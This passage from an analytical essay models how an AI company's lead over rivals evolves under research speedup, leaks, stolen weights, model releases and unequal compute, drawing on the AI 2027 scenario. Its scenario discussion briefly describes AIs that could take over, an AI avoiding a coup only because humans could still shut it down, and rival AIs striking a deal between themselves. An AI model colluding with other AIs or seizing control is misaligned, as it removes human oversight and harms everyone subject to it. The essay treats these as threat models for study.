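| 1.06 | AI Futures Model with Lifland's August 2026 estimates of research taste | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | AI Futures Model, December 2025 median | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The difference between 0.7 and 1.2 therefore matters far more to the follower than the difference between a multiplier of 25 and one of 12. At 0.7, the follower is too far behind to catch up in under a year, while at 1.2 the leader is still three months ahead after six and a half years but its AI is hardly any better than the follower's. These figures are based on fixed hardware and a constant rate, so they show the direction of the effect and are not a forecast.

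Forethought's model can also be used to estimate what a lead could become. It gives about a 40% chance that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into four months or less, and about a 10% chance that they would compress at least ten years that much. At the fastest point of such a takeoff, a company four months ahead would have a lead equal to at least three years of progress at the recent pace in the first case, and at least ten years in the second.

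If software has a hard limit, a follower three months behind would reach it three months after the leader, which would close the gap. The leader could still have a large advantage before then, but that advantage couldn't last longer than the original lag unless the leader used it to obstruct the follower.

### Leaks and stolen weights

The equal-compute model assumes that neither company learns from the other. Kokotajlo (2019) defended something close to this assumption in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In his model, companies choose whether to publish or hoard each discovery. A company can pull ahead of every rival by hoarding, even if the rest of the world combined makes more discoveries.

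Kokotajlo argued that research could become 10 to 100 times faster while leaks and spying sped up much less, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading, but he thought an AI company could keep secrets better than an entire economy.

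He later acknowledged that in this argument he had wrongly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. When shared ideas speed up everyone's research, the same number of private ideas gives a shorter lead. For example, private research that would take humans alone 1.25 years gives a three-month lead at a multiplier of 5. If published discoveries then raise both companies' multipliers to 50, and the leader has added no further secrets, its lead falls to nine days. Fast research therefore preserves a lead of months only if the leading company keeps most of the discoveries behind the speedup secret.

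Stealing a model's weights moves the follower forward in one step. Its new lag is the age of the stolen model plus the time needed to put it to use, and it stays there until something else changes. Higher multipliers make a lead look larger, but they also increase how much work a single theft saves the follower. In the three-month example, stealing the leader's newest model would save the follower about 3 human-only years at the SAR milestone and 18 at the SIAR milestone.

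### Releasing the best model or keeping it

A rival may be able to catch up by renting the leader's AI instead of stealing it. *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* describes a scenario in which OpenAI uses each model to train the next until it reaches GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead, without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asks whether anyone has shown that OpenAI could stop this legally or technically. He expects companies to avoid the problem by using their best models internally.

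The follower can overtake in this way only if GPT-8 supplies the methods used to build it as well as cheap labor. But even a follower that has to repeat all the research would gain a lot. Suppose it starts three months behind, and the leader releases each model after one month. The follower can then do research at the speed of a one-month-old model. At a multiplier of 5, it starts about 0.8 years of human-only research behind the released model, and this distance stays fixed because both now advance at the same rate. Once the released model's multiplier reaches 50, the follower can cover that distance in six days. Including the one-month release delay, its total lag has fallen from three months to about five weeks.

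In general, the lag shrinks toward the delay before release. If the leader delays a release for longer than the follower's lag, the release doesn't help the follower, which by then has an equally good model of its own. OpenBrain roughly follows this strategy in *AI 2027*. It keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself, and sells a smaller version of Agent-3 in July 2027, four months after the original arrives.

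A company that holds back a model loses revenue, though. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leading project could survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government, as DeepMind had done without making a profit. That is easier for a company with no close competitor. Lifland told AXRP that a closer race would probably reduce the gap between companies' internal and public models. Competition would then help keep the race close, because each release also helps the companies just behind.

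### Spending the lead on safety

The leader loses one month of its lead for each month of a complete pause, whatever the multipliers are. It loses less in a partial slowdown. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which could speed up research 70 times, and replaces it with Safer-1, which speeds it up only 20 times. In a month with Safer-1, the company does research that would have taken about nine days with Agent-4, so it loses around three weeks of its lead.

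OpenBrain also has to repeat work. Safer-2, the first model in that ending that is both transparent and aligned, arrives in January 2028 and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. That three-month delay is longer than OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. OpenBrain gets ahead again only because the US government gives it most of its American rivals' compute.

High multipliers could make the pause more productive if AI speeds up safety research as much as other research. But the people at OpenBrain can't trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good, so human judgment limits the pace of safety work. The safety team's speedup over the two months may therefore be much smaller than the multiplier, while the rival's capabilities advance at full speed.

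The authors also tried to write an ending in which solving the problem takes longer than two or three months. Lifland told AXRP that they had trouble making one realistic because believable geopolitical assumptions that allowed enough time were very hard to find.

### A closer race than the scenario assumed

AI 2027 has one clear leader partly because Lifland and his colleagues began writing it in early 2024, when OpenAI was probably ahead, and assumed that lead would last. By the time they published, several companies seemed closer together, but the story was hard to change. In August 2026, Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues "definitely think it's more likely it'll be close". He thought they could have foreseen this, because OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using much more compute than others, and compute was not going to stay concentrated in one company.

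The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain.

A one-month lead can still matter a great deal if the original multipliers are right. On the forecast's path, it equals 1.5 years of human-only progress when the leader reaches an SAR, 10 years at an SIAR and 70 years at ASI. The leader's multiplier at those points is 1.8, 3.5 and 4.6 times the follower's, compared with 3.5, 8.6 and 30 times for a three-month lead. A closer race makes the gap in ability much smaller but doesn't eliminate it, and the leader has much less time to use its advantage or to spend on safety.

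Lifland expects mixed effects from a close race. American companies that don't trust each other would be racing one another as well as China, which could make them less willing to slow down. But several companies with similar AI could keep each other in check, making it less likely that one of them gains control of everything.

### What would make a gap decisive

In the equal-compute model, the follower reaches each level of ability three months after the leader. The lead is therefore decisive only if the leader can do something in those three months that holds the follower back afterwards.

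The strongest argument that a head start could become decisive comes from military history. Kokotajlo suggested that Germany in 1939 could have defeated the entire world of 1910, and that a 30-year technological lead would have been decisive at several times in the past 300 years. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent to those 30 years. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

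On the forecast's path, a three-month lead grows to 30 human-only years less than three weeks after the leader reaches an SIAR. With the lowest multipliers, it has grown to only 29 by the time the leader reaches ASI. Kokotajlo's comparison is only a loose guide to what such a lead would mean, because the lead is in AI software research, whereas Germany's advantage over the armies of 1910 consisted of planes, tanks and the factories that built them. The research speedup multiplier doesn't measure how fast a company could turn better software into physical power.

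In the scenario, the lead isn't enough for a quick victory. In the race ending, where the gap is widest, both countries spend 2028 building weapons, and their AIs make a deal in 2029. OpenBrain's AI avoids an open coup because people have nuclear weapons and could still shut it down. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese AI is weaker but still bargains for a share of the resources in space. A rival that expects to lose may also act early, and China considers going to war if the United States won't agree to a mutual slowdown.

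Cyberattacks could work much sooner than new weapons. By February 2028 in the slowdown ending, American attacks are slowing DeepCent's progress by 40%. In the equal-compute model, this would add about 12 days to its lag each month while the attacks continued. A small lead could then become a lasting one, unless the follower learned to defend itself.

Lifland described two other quick ways to entrench a lead. The first is to buy chips from companies with worse AI, since the chips are worth far more to the leader. This could work between American companies, but China would be unlikely to sell its chips to OpenBrain. The second is to win the government's favor. A government that relied on one company's AI could help that company crush competitors whose models were almost as good, so even a one-month lead might be enough. He was unsure how strong these effects would be.

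Weaker competitors could also join forces. Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that sharing AI research would be harder than sharing trade, because progress depends on a few talented people talking in person. That reply is less convincing once AI does the research, since companies can share models, data and experimental results directly. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' research this way. A coalition would still have to form quickly, because a leader whose advantage comes from cyberattacks or political favor might need only weeks to secure it.

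## Separating the leader's algorithms from its compute

Better algorithms and more chips can both put an AI developer ahead, but a rival can copy only the algorithms. It can steal them, hire people who know them or rediscover them. Developers use chips to train the final model, to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and to run the AI agents that do the research.

A follower that has to make its own discoveries with half the leader's compute would fall nearly four months further behind over a one-year takeoff. Lower multipliers would lengthen this added lag. A follower that can copy the leader's discoveries needs far fewer chips, because most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took only a small part of its compute to train.

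### A follower with fewer chips

When both companies have the same compute, the follower's lag stays constant. Suppose instead that the follower has only a fraction *c* of the leader's compute throughout the takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed from informal polls that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 0.4 of their normal speed. If every tenfold cut has the same effect, then

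follower's relative speed = *c*^0.398.

The exponent is the one that turns a tenth into 0.4. Half the compute gives a relative speed of 0.76, so the follower needs 1/0.76, or 1.32, times as long to do the same research. Its lag at the end is therefore

final lag = starting lag + (1/relative speed − 1) × length of the leader's takeoff.

With half the compute, the lag grows by 0.32 times the leader's takeoff time, or 3.8 months if the takeoff lasts a year. With a tenth of the compute, it grows by 1.5 times the takeoff time, or 18 months.

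The scenario fits this formula well. In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind with about half of OpenBrain's compute. OpenBrain then takes three months to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, which by the formula should add about a month to DeepCent's lag. In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind in November. The same people wrote the story and chose the 0.4, so this match doesn't validate the number.

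Kokotajlo and Lifland define every company's multiplier as if the company had OpenBrain's staff and compute, so DeepCent's multiplier of 10 that August measures how good its AI is and doesn't include its shortage of chips. With half the chips, DeepCent's research would go only about 7.6 times as fast as OpenBrain's would without AI.

### Why lower multipliers make chips worth more time

Lower multipliers lengthen the takeoff, which gives the leader's extra chips longer to add to its lead.

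| Multipliers | Leader's takeoff | Added lag with half the compute | Added lag with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 | 0.86 years | 3.3 months | 15 months |
| Moderately lower: 3, 18, 180 and 1,440 | 1.3 years | 5 months | 23 months |
| All four halved | 1.7 years | 6.5 months | 31 months |
| All four low: 2.6, 10, 40 and 140 | 3.2 years | 12 months | 58 months |

A leader that starts three months ahead also finishes three months ahead, whatever the multipliers. Having twice the follower's compute gains the leader about as much time as that head start with the original multipliers, and four times as much with the lowest set.

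A lead can last more months without being a larger gap in ability. Halving all four multipliers doubles the time both companies need, so when the leader finishes, the follower is as far along as it would have been with the original multipliers. If they start level and the follower has half the compute, the leader's multiplier is then about 19 times the follower's in both cases (2,000 against 104 originally, or 1,000 against 52 after halving). The slower takeoff does give the leader more time, which it could use for safety work before the follower catches up.

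The formula also assumes that the ratio between the companies' compute stays fixed, which is less plausible in a long takeoff. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At that rate, chips added during a three-year takeoff would provide 96% of the total by its end, so a company that began with half its rival's chips could finish with more.

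### How far to trust the 0.4

The next table shows how the added lag in a one-year takeoff depends on the guess.

| Research speed with a tenth of the compute | Speed with half | Added lag with half | Added lag with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 2 months | 8 months |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 3.8 months | 18 months |
| 0.35 | 0.73 | 4.4 months | 22 months |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 7.5 months | 4 years |
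| 0.1 | 0.5 | 12 months | 9 years |

The 0.6 and 0.2 are the median and lowest answers from the Slack poll. The 0.35 follows from a model by Greenblatt that *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. The 0.35 is close to 0.4, but this is mild support at best, since the exponents are also a modeler's choice. In the last row, research slows in full proportion to compute, as it would if extra labor could not replace experiments at all.

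The uncertainty amounts to months for a follower with half the leader's compute, but it is larger for a follower with a tenth, which could be either a serious competitor or too far behind to compete.

The follower can also change how it uses its chips. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments and 6% to run AI researchers. Another 13% will serve customers, and most of the rest will go to training models and generating data. A follower with half the chips and the same split would have half as many AI researchers and half the experiment compute, but the 0.32 accounts only for the reduced experiment compute.

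A follower with half the leader's chips could run as many AI researchers as the leader by giving them 12% of its chips instead of 6%. Taking the extra 6% from experiments would raise the added lag from 0.32 to 0.42 of the leader's takeoff time. If the follower also stopped serving customers and ran experiments on those chips, the added lag would fall to 0.23. A state-backed project like DeepCent could do this more easily than a company that needs the revenue. A follower with only a tenth of the leader's chips would have to use 60% of its own to match the leader's AI workforce.

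The takeoff forecast holds compute fixed, so it leaves out any speedup from compute growth. Dean projects that the leading company's experiment compute will grow more than fivefold during 2027, because the company gets more chips and uses a larger share of them for research. Under the exponent from the polls, this growth alone would nearly double the pace of research.

### How many chips each side has

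In *AI 2027*, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and the group of companies led by DeepCent uses almost half of it. Dean puts the leading American company's share at 14% at about that time, so DeepCent's group has a little over 40% as much. He projects that China will then concentrate its chips in one national effort, which will have 12% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, while the American leader will have 15% to 20%.

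The American side of this forecast has held up well so far. Dean expected the leading company to average the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million.

China seems to have much less compute than the scenario assumed. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. EU 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites a figure of 11.5% from the same database, but that is a share of electrical power. Less efficient chips use more power for the same work, so the 5% figure is the better guide to how much research China's chips can support. Even 5% may be too low, because Chinese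 developers also use chips they don't own. Dean assumed they use about half of the compute owned outside the United States and China's largest companies, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore.

If the world had 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as Dean projected, OpenAI was using about 10% of them. Chinese companies' total compute was then about half of OpenAI's, so a project with half of China's chips would have had a quarter as much compute as OpenAI. At that ratio, the project's lag would grow by almost nine months over a one-year takeoff. DeepCent's position in the scenario therefore depends on China both getting more chips and combining them.

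The differences among American companies are smaller. The next table applies the formula to Epoch AI's central estimates, treating OpenAI as the leader.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Relative to OpenAI | Added lag over a one-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 0.91 | 0.5 months |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.68 | 2 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1 million | 0.57 | 3 months |
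| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.35 | 6 months |

Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI, since its interval runs from 1 to 2.5 million. The totals also include chips that serve customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The order could soon change, since Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending was growing only threefold. Among the top three, the differences in chips are too small and too temporary to secure a lead of many months, so such a lead would have to come mainly from algorithms that the others don't have.

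### What drove recent progress

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the most direct evidence from inside a leading company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

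That is less than five times the 2 × 10^25 operations that *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4, a model from 2023. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 operations by early 2026, at least 40 times as much as most of the Claude models used. Yet the forecasters calculated that Anthropic's speedup from AI in late 2026 was a few months ahead of OpenBrain's. The scenario seems to have overestimated how much training compute that level of ability would take.

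Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the largest, such as Mythos, may well have used more compute. Anthropic may also be unusual. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If he is right, part of Anthropic's edge is algorithmic, and competitors could in principle copy it.

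*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) estimates that efficiency improves sixfold each year, which also suggests that algorithms matter more. Over three years, that is a 216-fold gain, far more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

But finding those algorithms also took compute. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months at 40% of their maximum speed. That is less than 3% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The rest could run experiments, generate data and serve customers. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

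Tadepalli goes further, arguing that research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. When researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. After allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's guess of 80%. He means compute for experiments, not the training compute that METR had ruled out. If he is right, Anthropic's research speedup multiplier is lower than METR's figures imply, and a follower without the extra chips could not get the same acceleration just by using equally good AI.

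### What a copying follower still needs

A follower that copies every discovery can skip most of the experiments, but it still has to train the model. If it has half the leader's training compute, it needs algorithms twice as efficient to get an equally good model. At a sixfold gain per year, algorithmic efficiency doubles in 4.6 months and increases tenfold in 15 months. At a research speedup multiplier of 10, these times would shrink to two weeks and seven weeks, as long as further gains were no harder to find. When algorithms improve this fast and spread freely, having less training compute delays a follower only briefly.

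It may cause no delay if frontier training runs stay small. A follower with a tenth of Anthropic's chips could still complete a run of 10^26 operations. backslashN saw this as a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a developer with few chips could use published algorithms in dangerous ways.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that algorithms spread freely. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report suggest that its methods are worth copying and that it can keep some of them secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that some improvements may also work only with one company's combination of models, hardware and agent software. It concludes that developers with little compute still catch up in the long run, provided that the field's shared algorithmic progress doesn't stop completely. But a takeoff of a year or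 two may end before they catch up.

### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Even a perfect copy may be less useful to a company with fewer chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to perform as well. Multiplying the gains from individual improvements gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9. The takeoff forecast's lists of speedup factors may overstate the total in the same way. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested still left the total below 100.

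Most of the missing gain came from changes that help more as training runs grow. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to transformers. In the experiments, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the size of 2023 training runs makes them 352 times as efficient. Another was a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold at the 2023 size, and these two changes provided 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

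Their results also allow a rough estimate of how much a developer with less compute would gain by copying the leader's algorithms. The efficiency of modern transformers relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% each time training compute grows 4.1-fold. A developer that copied the transformer but had fewer chips than the leader would therefore also get less from each chip. With half the leader's compute, its efficiency gain would be about 79% as large as the leader's, and with a tenth, about 45% as large.

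This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model trained had only 29 million parameters. The data also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. Kaplan's figures suggest scale matters less for the newer improvements. If training compute has grown less than fivefold since GPT-4, larger training runs can't explain much of the progress since.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case. Instead of simply multiplying the quality of the algorithms, *A*, by training compute, *T*, its formula for capability, *C*, is

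*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

Better algorithms now help only until *A* reaches *T*. Beyond that point, capability equals *T*², so a follower with half the training compute has a quarter of the leader's capability even if it copies all of the leader's algorithms. New algorithms don't help the leader either until it has more training compute, so a takeoff would stop on fixed hardware.

The real effect is probably much less extreme. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that dependence on scale makes a takeoff on fixed hardware less likely, but guesses that the effect is small. Companies probably compare each year's algorithms with the previous year's, when training runs were only a few times smaller, rather than with those from ten years earlier. In his made-up example, a company finds that its new algorithms are about three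 times as efficient, but it would have measured 2.5 times if its training compute had not grown.

On a logarithmic scale, that difference lowers the rate of algorithmic progress by about a fifth. Davidson's best estimate of *r*, the parameter that determines whether progress accelerates, is 1.2, and reducing it by a fifth would put it just below the threshold of 1. He asks companies to train their newest algorithms at the previous year's scale and publish the measurements, which would settle the question.

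A follower with too few chips might also look for different algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests researchers may have found so many methods that work better at large scale because they expected their training runs to keep growing. A company that expected no more chips would have reason to look for methods that work well at its current scale.

The leader's secrets are also more valuable to steal when an algorithm's benefits depend on scale. A follower with only enough compute for small tests might discard an algorithm that helps only in large runs. If it learns that the leader uses the algorithm in its best model, it can commit its chips to one large run without repeating the failed large runs from which the leader learned what works.
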